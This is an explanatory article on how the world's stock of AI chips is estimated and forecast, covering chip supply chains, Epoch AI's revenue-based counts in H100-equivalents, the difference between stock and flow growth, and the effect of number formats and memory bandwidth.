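# Projected and actual growth of the world's stock of AI chips

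## What the stock of AI chips is and how the chips are made

The world's stock of AI chips is the total computing power, on a given date, of all processors specialized for artificial intelligence. Researchers, chip companies and market analysts have published forecasts of how fast this stock would grow, which can now be checked against shipments from 2022 to late 2026. The comparison matters because computing power is one of the main inputs to AI progress. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from using better ones and 33% from longer training runs.

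Anyone who predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability therefore has to assume something about how much hardware will exist by then. Takeoff models, which estimate how fast AI goes from partly automating work to far exceeding human ability, use hardware growth as an input. If chips arrive more slowly than in the model, its predicted dates are probably too early.

### What counts as an AI chip

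Training or running a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialized for this parallel arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips that drew the images in video games. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are designed more narrowly for the operations that neural networks use most, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Its Nvidia count excludes gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars.

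One AI chip may do many times the work of another, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of shipments, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts another chip by dividing the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. "8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits, and "dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e.

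Converting chip counts to H100e can greatly change how quantities of different chips compare. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023, Google received about 388,000 units of a small chip called the TPU v5e, while Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s and H200s. In H100e, the Google chips amount to about 77,000, less than a fifth of the Nvidia total.

H100e measures theoretical peak speed. Two chips with the same peak rating can do different amounts of real work, depending on the task, and using a different number format would change how many H100e some chips count as. Measuring in H100e is still far better than counting chips, and quantities of computing power below are in H100e unless otherwise noted.

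### Stock and flow

The stock is all the AI chips in existence on a given date, and the flow is what the industry adds to the stock in a quarter or a year. People often quote a growth rate without saying whether it describes the stock or the flow, and the two rates can differ for years.

Suppose the world starts with 1 unit of AI computing power, no chips wear out, and the industry adds 2 units in the first year.

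| Year | Flow | Growth of flow | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | | 3 | |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0× | 9 | 3.0× |
| 3 | 18 | 3.0× | 27 | 3.0× |
| 4 | 36 | 2.0× | 63 | 2.3× |
| 5 | 72 | 2.0× | 135 | 2.1× |
| 6 | 72 | 1.0× | 207 | 1.5× |

In year 4 the flow slows from tripling to doubling, but the stock still grows 2.3 times. In year 6 the factories produce the same amount as the year before, yet the stock grows by half because 72 new units are added to 135 old ones. The stock's growth depends on the size of the flow relative to the existing stock, and whether the flow is speeding up matters only later. A slowdown therefore appears in the flow first and may not be noticeable in the stock for a year or two. Real estimates show a smaller gap of the same kind. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock grew threefold in 2025, while new installed computing power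 grew 2.7 times over 2024.

Fast growth also means that most of the stock is recent. If annual additions have grown by a constant factor *g* for a long time, the latest year's additions make up 1 − 1/*g* of the stock, and the latest two years' additions make up 1 − 1/*g*². If *g* is 2.5, those shares are 60% and 84%. Epoch AI can therefore start its Nvidia data in 2022 and leave retired chips in its count without making its total much less accurate.

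### Growth factors and doubling times

Forecasters express growth either as a factor per year or as a doubling time. For a yearly growth factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*. A factor of 2.5 therefore gives 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about nine months. Quarterly growth gives the same result without logarithms. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 26% a quarter, and 1.26³ is about 2.0, so the quantity doubles in three quarters.

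In an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, with a doubling time of nine months. In January 2026, Epoch AI had published a figure of 3.3 times a year, equivalent to a doubling every seven months. The two figures measure different things, since the January figure is the average growth of the stock since 2022, while the October figure is the growth of the flow since 2024.

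Mixing them up would lead to large errors, because growth factors compound. Over four years, a quantity that grows 3.3 times a year is multiplied by about 119, which is three times the factor of 39 that results from growth of 2.5 times a year.

The gap also matters for individual AI companies, which can't outgrow the world's stock indefinitely. Suppose a company holds a tenth of the stock and expands its own computing power fourfold a year, roughly the pace that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The company would need the entire stock after eight years if the stock triples every year, or after about five if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Well before then, chip production would limit how fast the company could expand.

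### From a design to a working machine

That output depends on a long chain of firms, which can be traced through a single chip, the B300. It belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation and was the company's main product by late 2025.

Nvidia designs the chip and owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers specify what the circuit should do, test the logic in simulation, and use design software to turn it into a physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. The layout then goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia's competitors. (Huawei is the main exception. US export controls cut it off from TSMC, and it relies on a separate manufacturing chain.)

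TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. As Grunewald and Phenicie describe the process, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away material where the pattern leaves it exposed. It repeats this layer by layer over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. A finished logic wafer contains dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing. Some dies always have defects, and the share that works is called the yield. Each Blackwell GPU needs two working dies.

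High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies the dies with the data they work on. It consists of memory chips stacked vertically and connected by wiring that runs straight down through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200, which preceded the Blackwell generation.

The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into one component. TSMC's process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the computing dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Packaging cannot begin until the memory arrives. A failed attempt can also ruin the dies and memory,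 so losses at this stage are expensive.

In the *Methodology* for its data on chip components, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC completes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that the chip enters packaging about eight weeks before the sale. A memory shortage in the spring may therefore not affect sales until the summer.

The packaged chip must then be built into a computer. *Business*, a chapter of Nvidia's 2026 annual filing, names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Most Blackwell GPUs go into a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 of them with 36 ordinary processors. The racks are then installed in a data center. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double that. Epoch AI tries to count a chip once the buyer has it ready to install, so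 the stock at any date includes some chips that are not yet running.

Every AI chip needs all of its parts, so the scarcest part limits output. If suppliers can provide logic dies for 100 chips, packaging for 90 and memory for 70, the industry can ship only 70 chips, and a new packaging line would not increase that number. The scarcest part has changed from year to year.

### Who buys the chips

Nvidia sells to cloud companies, AI developers, other businesses and governments, according to its annual report (Nvidia, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other firms use much of this computing power, because AI developers commonly rent it from a cloud company instead of buying chips.

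Some hyperscalers also design chips for their own data centers, known as custom chips, usually with a partner that handles the later stages of engineering. Google, for instance, sets the overall architecture of the TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon develops Trainium in its own Annapurna Labs, with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Custom chips make a hyperscaler less dependent on Nvidia, but they do little to relieve the supply chain as a whole, since they need the same wafers, memory and packaging.

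### Why a forecast can differ from the record

A forecast can differ from the recorded figure because the two count different things. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, counting each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. Epoch AI counts each package as one chip, so it takes his statement to mean three million chips. A forecast of three million packages would have been correct but would have looked 50% too low next to Huang's figure. Similar mismatches arise when one figure is in chips and the other in H100 equivalents (H100e), when one measures the total stock and the other the chips added over a period, or when one covers only Nvidia's sales and the other covers every company's.

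When a forecast and the actual figure use the same units, the forecaster may still have misjudged how much factories could produce. A forecaster can easily project TSMC's packaging capacity correctly but overlook the supply of memory, or assume that a supplier cannot expand faster than it has in the past.

Or the forecaster may have misjudged what buyers would pay for. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts extrapolated from 2021 orders had no such jump in their data.

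Errors about factories and errors about buyers are hard to tell apart, since factories expand in response to the orders they expect. Nvidia says in its filing that in periods of growth it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure future supply. What suppliers can make this year therefore depends partly on how much demand they and their customers foresaw when they committed the money. Prices and waiting times help somewhat to separate the two kinds of error. If buyers are bidding up chip prices and waiting for delivery, more demand would not have put more chips in data centers that quarter, though it might have increased factory capacity two years later.

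## How the world's stock of AI chips is estimated

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips. Nvidia reports its revenue from them every quarter but rarely the number sold, and Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. For most companies, Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips from revenue. It splits the AI chip revenue from a given period among the models on sale at the time and divides each part by an estimated price.

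### From revenue to chips

In the quarter ending on January 26, 2025, for example, Nvidia had about $11 billion of revenue from its new Blackwell generation. Epoch AI assumes that software and cloud services bring in 1% to 5% of Nvidia's computing revenue, which leaves about $10.7 billion for hardware. It puts the price of the main Blackwell chip, the B200, between $33,000 and $42,000. Dividing the hardware revenue by the middle of that range, about $37,200, gives 287,000 chips.

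Nvidia's fiscal quarter began in late October, so about five-sevenths of it fell in 2024. If sales were spread evenly over the quarter, as Epoch AI assumes, around 205,000 of the chips were sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's published table lists 201,000. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so these chips add roughly half a million H100e to the stock.

The split of sales between chip models is partly guesswork, because Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by chip. The researchers infer it from remarks on earnings calls, for example that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-center computing revenue in spring 2025. Prices vary between buyers and are mostly secret. Nvidia also sells some GPUs inside complete servers, and by one estimate an eight-GPU H100 server costs 38% more than its GPUs alone. Counting all the revenue from these servers as chip revenue would overestimate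 the number of chips. Most servers come from other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, so the error is probably below 10%, and the researchers widened their price ranges to allow for it.

A Monte Carlo simulation is used to measure the combined uncertainty. A program draws each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval. For the 201,000 B200s, the interval runs from 172,000 to 235,000. Most intervals in the database are wider, spanning a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI. Adding up many quarters doesn't necessarily make the total more precise, because the same error can affect all of them. For example, if the assumed price of a B200 is 10% too high, the count is too low in every quarter.

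### Why confidence differs between companies

Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which reports the relevant revenue and has disclosed some totals. According to Huang, Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips but not in H100e, because one Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 Hoppers. Huang's numbers come to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, or 7% less. The real gap is smaller if Nvidia sold more of the cheaper and weaker B100 than the model assumes.

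The Hopper estimate agrees with Nvidia's figure partly because the researchers adjusted it to agree, so that half of the check is also weaker than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, they fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made them use higher prices than they intended. The corrected model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged. Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it is 15% too low.

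Google's chips require an extra step. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, around 65% of it from custom chips. Epoch AI estimates that about $12 billion of this came from Google. It then estimates the price of each TPU by adding up the cost of silicon, memory, packaging and other parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. This gives $12,000 for the TPU v7. Another research firm estimates $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

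The assumed mix of chip models can matter even more than the price. In January 2026, after feedback from experts, the researchers concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than they had thought. Epoch AI reports that this conclusion and a revised estimate of Broadcom's margins raised the estimated computing power of Google's chips by 36% but their estimated cost by less than 3%.

Epoch AI bases its estimate for AMD mainly on a statement that revenue from AI GPUs exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it combines other analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

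The researchers are least confident about Amazon, and their first estimate for it was far too high. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) had no chip revenue figures to start from, so it estimated from satellite images and Amazon's statements that two large data centers built for the AI company Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The researchers guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that the total was just over 1.4 million.

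Both steps were wrong. Epoch AI now puts about 1 million chips at the two sites, which is over 70% of the total. A better estimate was available in early 2025, when the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. You et al. thought this looked too low, but the revised figure for 2025 is also 1.1 million. The error had nearly doubled the count for Amazon, but correcting it removed only around 0.7 million H100e, which is under 4% of the world's stock.

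### The series from 2022 to 2026

The table below sums the estimates for all chips in the late January 2026 version of Epoch AI's database. That version was incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, so the entries for that quarter and the full year come from later totals.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Whole year | Sold since start of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
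| 2023 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.90 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.89 | about 4 | about 13 | about 20 |

*Computing power of AI chips sold, in millions of H100e.*

The later Trainium2 correction would lower the figure for 2024 by about 0.1 million and the figures for the first three quarters of 2025 by about 0.4 million in total. Even so, the industry sold more than twice as much computing power in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2022 and 2023 combined.

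Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which announced the database in January 2026, gave a lower total for the same period, more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia's data ended in October at the time, and the total for the end of 2025 rose to about 20 million once the remaining sales were added.

Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The industry had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the stock a year later was probably a little over 30 million. This implies sales of 11 or 12 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. In the third quarter, TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e, up from about 0.8 million a year earlier. If total sales keep growing at their trend since 2024, the stock will be around 50 million H100e at the end of 2026.

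### Why the growth estimates differ

Epoch AI has published at least three estimates of how fast AI computing power is growing. The lowest, which covers only Nvidia chips, is that their total computing power had grown by a factor of 2.3 per year since 2019. That estimate includes the slower years before ChatGPT and mostly predates Blackwell, since Hopper chips made up 77% of Nvidia's total at the time.

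The January 2026 estimate covers all the designers in the database and puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI presents this as the growth of total capacity but derived it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. The October figure of 2.5 times a year also describes quarterly sales, so most of the difference must come from the years each estimate covers.

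In the quarterly table, the growth rate of sales depends heavily on the years chosen. Sales were 5.9 times as high in the last quarter of 2023 as in the last quarter of 2022, in line with the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI reports for 2023. They then grew 4.2-fold in the year and a half from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6-fold a year. An average since 2022 combines these two periods. It is a fair summary of the past, but a forecaster who extends it assumes that something like the surge of 2023 will happen again.

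The January estimate is also sensitive to its last data point. An exponential trend fitted to the table through the third quarter of 2025 gives growth of about 3.9 times a year. Adding the fourth quarter, for which the January data included only a few weeks of Nvidia's sales, lowers the result to 3.4. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 may therefore be too low for the period it describes.

Changes in coverage have the opposite effect, making growth look faster than it was. The database covers Nvidia's sales from the start of 2022 and Google's from late that year, but those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Sales in the whole table grew 4.1-fold in 2024, while those of Nvidia and Google grew 3.1-fold. Epoch AI expects the effect on its trend to be minimal, because the late additions were less than 10% of all computing power sold up to early 2024. But the trend is fitted to quarterly sales,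 and in the January version the late additions made up a quarter of sales in the first three months of 2024. Estimates that start in 2024 avoid this problem, which is another reason to prefer the October figure.

### Has growth slowed further?

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has kept slowing since 2024. The evidence is not statistically significant, and it may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

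A lull like this can follow the switch to a new generation of chips. During the switch, each new chip adds more H100e than the one it replaces, so sales in H100e rise faster than the number of chips sold. Once the whole product line is new, growth has to come from selling more chips. Total sales rose by 21% or 22% a quarter in mid-2024, then by about 40% in each of the two quarters when Blackwell was replacing Hopper, and by 12% and 28% in the next two. The move from the B200 to the B300 during 2025 didn't add to growth, since both count as about 2.5 H100e.

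Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, had not yet contributed any revenue by the end of July 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) gives Nvidia's data-center revenue for the latest quarter as $89 billion, up from $41 billion a year earlier. Blackwell was the main product in both quarters, so Nvidia's sales in H100e probably also a little more than doubled. That is slightly slower than the 2.5-fold trend. If the lull before Rubin explains the slowdown, growth should pick up again when Rubin chips appear in Nvidia's results.

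### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, by which time the industry had sold 20 million.

The figure of 16 million running chips is inferred from sales. It is the number sold by the end of September, assuming that installation takes one quarter. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running. The best evidence on the delay comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025, it said this happened "within weeks". The full delay between sale and use could be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server manufacturer, well before a cloud company receives them.

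When the stock of chips is growing fast, even a short delay between sale and installation means that a large share of the chips sold are not yet running. If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and installation takes *L* years, the share that is running is *g*^(−*L*). With *g* = 3, a delay of three months leaves 76% of the stock running, and a delay of six months leaves 58%. A constant delay does not change the growth rate, since the running stock follows the same path a little later. But if a shortage of power or buildings made the delay longer, the running stock would grow more slowly than the stock of chips sold.

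### What the count leaves out

The yearly series gives an upper limit on the error from counting retired chips. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. Many of them are probably still in use, since Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years.

Chips from companies outside the database may be a larger omission. Epoch AI thinks they make up less than 10% of the world's stock, based partly on its researchers' general knowledge of the industry. At the end of 2025, that limit would have allowed for up to about 2 million H100e of uncounted chips, more than the recorded sales of 2022 and 2023 combined. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, most of them probably much weaker than an H100. Intel hoped to sell at least 200,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each about equal to an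 H100 on paper, but it later wrote off $361 million of inventory and probably missed that target. Microsoft and startups such as Cerebras also make AI chips and publish little about how many.

### Checks against other records

Supply-chain data provide one independent check on estimated chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch calculates the memory, packaging and wafers those sales would have required and compares the results with outside estimates of what suppliers produced. If the chips needed more memory than the world made, the sales estimate would be too high. The Trainium2 episode suggests that such checks deserve more weight than they got at first.

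Comparing databases can also expose mistakes. A separate Epoch AI *Changelog* for its data on who owns AI chips reports a correction of about 1 million H100e in April 2026. The researchers had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners, which inflated the total by about 5%. Fixing this brought the ownership data into line with the sales data.

Surveys of data centers instead add up the sites that researchers can identify. Since owners don't announce every site, these surveys are better for setting a minimum than for estimating the total. The two Anthropic data centers, for instance, correctly showed that Amazon had at least a million Trainium2s, but the guess about how many more there were elsewhere was wrong.

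Survey coverage is particularly poor in China, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds. Surveys can also mislead about growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for total chip sales. The two rates are compatible if companies are putting a growing share of their chips in the biggest sites.

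Customs records are more useful for showing where chips went than for estimating the size of the stock, because they give the value of shipments in dollars, and converting that value to a number of chips again requires assuming a price. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview of its hardware research, reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which surveyed individual systems, found shares of 75% and 15%. The similar figure for the American share supports that estimate.

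Import and export records for the same trade don't always match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Even if the whole gap were Blackwell servers at about $45,000 per chip, it would amount to about 70,000 chips, or less than 1% of the world's stock. Smuggling on that scale would affect estimates of China's share, but the global total already includes the chips because Nvidia counted them as sales.

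## How number formats change the count

An H100e is a ratio of two rated speeds, and a chip's rated speed depends on how many bits each number uses. Most chips have about the same H100e value in any format, but a few count for twice as much in one format as in another. A series that switches formats partway through can greatly exaggerate growth.

The basic circuit of an AI chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time* explains that this counts as two operations. A chip with 1,000 of these circuits, each working a billion times a second, is therefore rated at 2 trillion operations per second. The rating stays the same even if the rest of the chip can't deliver numbers fast enough to keep the circuits busy.

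### Why shorter numbers are faster

Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 small multiplications, because each digit of one must be multiplied by each digit of the other. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only 16. Multiplier circuits scale in a similar way, so halving the number of digits shrinks the circuit to roughly a quarter of its size. The wiring and storage around it shrink only by half, because a channel that carries 64 numbers of 16 bits can carry 128 numbers of 8 bits. Chip designers usually get about twice as many operations per second each time they halve the number of digits.

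Until the mid-2010s, most developers trained neural networks with 32-bit numbers. In 2017, Nvidia's V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of 16-bit numbers at once. With them, the chip was rated at 125 trillion operations per second, compared with about 16 trillion at 32 bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts the typical gain from switching to 16-bit tensor cores at roughly tenfold, based on limited data. Shorter numbers explain only about a factor of two, and most of the rest comes from the tensor cores.

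In 2022, the H100 added an 8-bit format suited to training, and Blackwell later added a 4-bit one. Epoch AI bases its H100e figures on 8-bit operations because it understands that 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference (running finished models) and for training at the major labs.

Neural networks tolerate rounding better than most software, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Developers therefore often use 4 bits for some of the work and longer numbers for the rest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), for example, models an AI system that stores its weights (the numbers it learned in training) in 4 bits and uses 8 bits for attention, the step that relates each word to earlier ones. Mixing formats limits the speedup from 4-bit numbers. If three-quarters of an 8-bit program's running time can move to 4 bits and that part runs twice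 as fast, the whole program runs only 1.6 times as fast.

### Dense and sparse ratings

Since 2020, Nvidia's data-center GPUs have been able to skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Nvidia publishes a "sparse" rating for this case, usually twice the dense one. At 8 bits, the H100 has a sparse rating of 3,958 trillion operations per second and a dense rating of 1,979 trillion. To get the higher speed, developers have to set half of a model's weights to zero in this pattern. That can make the model less accurate, and few developers do this with large language models.

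When Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, it advertised 20,000 trillion operations per second, a figure for sparse 4-bit operations. The dense 4-bit rating is half as high, and the dense 8-bit rating is half of that. Dividing the dense 8-bit rating by the H100's gives 2.5 H100e per chip. A forecaster who used the advertised figure instead would have counted each chip as about 10 H100e, a fourfold overestimate.

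### Three ways to count the same chip

Besides 8-bit operations, analysts use 16-bit operations and total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The US government uses total processing performance in its export controls, calculated with whichever number format gives a chip the highest value. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress with detailed forecasts, also counts hardware this way. Epoch AI uses the same kind of unit, bit-operations per second, in its price-performance data.

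The table gives ratings in trillions of dense operations per second, then the H100e under each yardstick. The B200 and B300 figures are for the GB200 and GB300, the versions used in 72-chip racks.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e, 16-bit | H100e, 8-bit | H100e, total processing performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
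| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Google's TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while the H100 is about twice as fast, so an 8-bit comparison gives the TPU v4 half the value of a 16-bit one. The TPU v4's total processing performance is 275 × 16 = 4,400 and the H100's is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so by this measure a TPU v4 is 0.28 H100e, the same as in the 16-bit comparison. Which figure is more useful depends on the work. A company that trains in 16 bits would need about four TPU v4s to match an H100, but about seven if it could switch to 8 bits.

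The B300 differs from the B200 only in the 4-bit column, where it is 50% faster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. Counting by total processing performance instead of 8-bit operations would add about 1.3 H100e per GB300, or 1.9 million in all, which is nearly 10% of the world's stock at the time.

### How much growth comes from narrower formats

Epoch AI rates every chip at 8 bits, so its stock series mostly avoids this problem. A series that rated each chip in its fastest format would have grown much faster in 2025.

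Measured at 8 bits, the stock grew 2.9-fold in 2025, from 6.9 million H100e to about 20 million. If Blackwell chips are counted at their 4-bit speed and the H100 at its 8-bit speed, a B200 counts as about 5 H100e and a B300 as about 7.6. The stock at the end of 2025 included 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, so its total rises to about 32 million H100e. The total for the end of 2024 rises only slightly, to 7.4 million, because it included only about 200,000 B200s. By this count, the same stock of chips grew 4.4-fold in 2025.

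Some of the extra growth is real for users whose work runs well in 4 bits, but they get it only once, when they switch. Extending the 4.4-fold rate into the future assumes another switch of the same size every year.

Number formats also have a large effect over longer periods. The rated speed of Nvidia's chips rose 120-fold in about eight years, or 1.8-fold a year, from the V100's 125 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to the B300's 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. With both chips measured at 16 bits, it rose 20-fold, or about 1.45-fold a year. The remaining factor of six came from narrower formats and is 37% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This is a rough estimate from two chips, and starting from the 32-bit era would add at least one more doubling.

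There is little room left for such gains. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed, those two would yield a fourfold gain, short of the earlier sixfold one. Designers can still devote more of a chip to 4-bit arithmetic, as Nvidia did with the B300, and developers can move more of their work to 4 bits, but both options have limits, and training in very short formats is harder than inference. A forecast that extends the 120-fold series therefore needs another source of improvement to replace these gains.

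### When memory sets the pace

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and kept its arithmetic speed low enough to stay under an American limit on total processing performance. It counts as only 0.15 H100e by every measure in the table. But it can read about 4 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so for some inference work it is about as good as an H100, or better.

An AI model handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, at a speed usually limited by arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with a cache of intermediate results from the text so far.

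Epoch AI calculates whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 GB200s. In 4 bits the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One reading can serve many users at once. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, memory is the limit up to about 870 simultaneous requests, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that. With 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at around 130 requests, because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the amount of data to read.

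Shorter numbers also help when the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read from memory, because 4-bit weights take half as long to read as 8-bit weights. Faster arithmetic doesn't help in that case. A rack of GB300s has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, though its larger memory lets it serve more users at once.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold since the start of 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, which has grown 4.1-fold a year. Its work on inference estimates that computing power has grown 3.4-fold a year. The researchers calculated total bandwidth by multiplying each chip's shipments by its bandwidth. Nvidia reports the H100 and H200 together. The two chips have the same rated speed, but the H200 has much faster memory, so the researchers had to infer from six public data points when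 it replaced the H100.

Epoch AI estimates that bandwidth grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. The 90% interval for its January estimate of computing power growth reaches 4.1, so the difference between the two rates is less certain than it looks. Still, bandwidth is at least not falling behind computing power as it did on earlier hardware. In Epoch AI's older data on individual chips, memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3 years.

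### The Inference Performance Index

A chip's arithmetic speed or bandwidth alone doesn't show how many users it can serve, and its measured output depends on how long each user is willing to wait. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from tests of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. A system serving 1,536 requests at once produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. The same type of system serving five requests produced 161 tokens per second per user but about 800 in total, so total output was 61 times as high in the first case.

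In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which handles this by comparing chips on a fixed workload. The workload represents AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and often have to keep long texts in memory. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and expresses each chip's modeled capacity in GB300 equivalents.

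By this measure, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times as high. Connections between chips explain part of the difference. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the modeled capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

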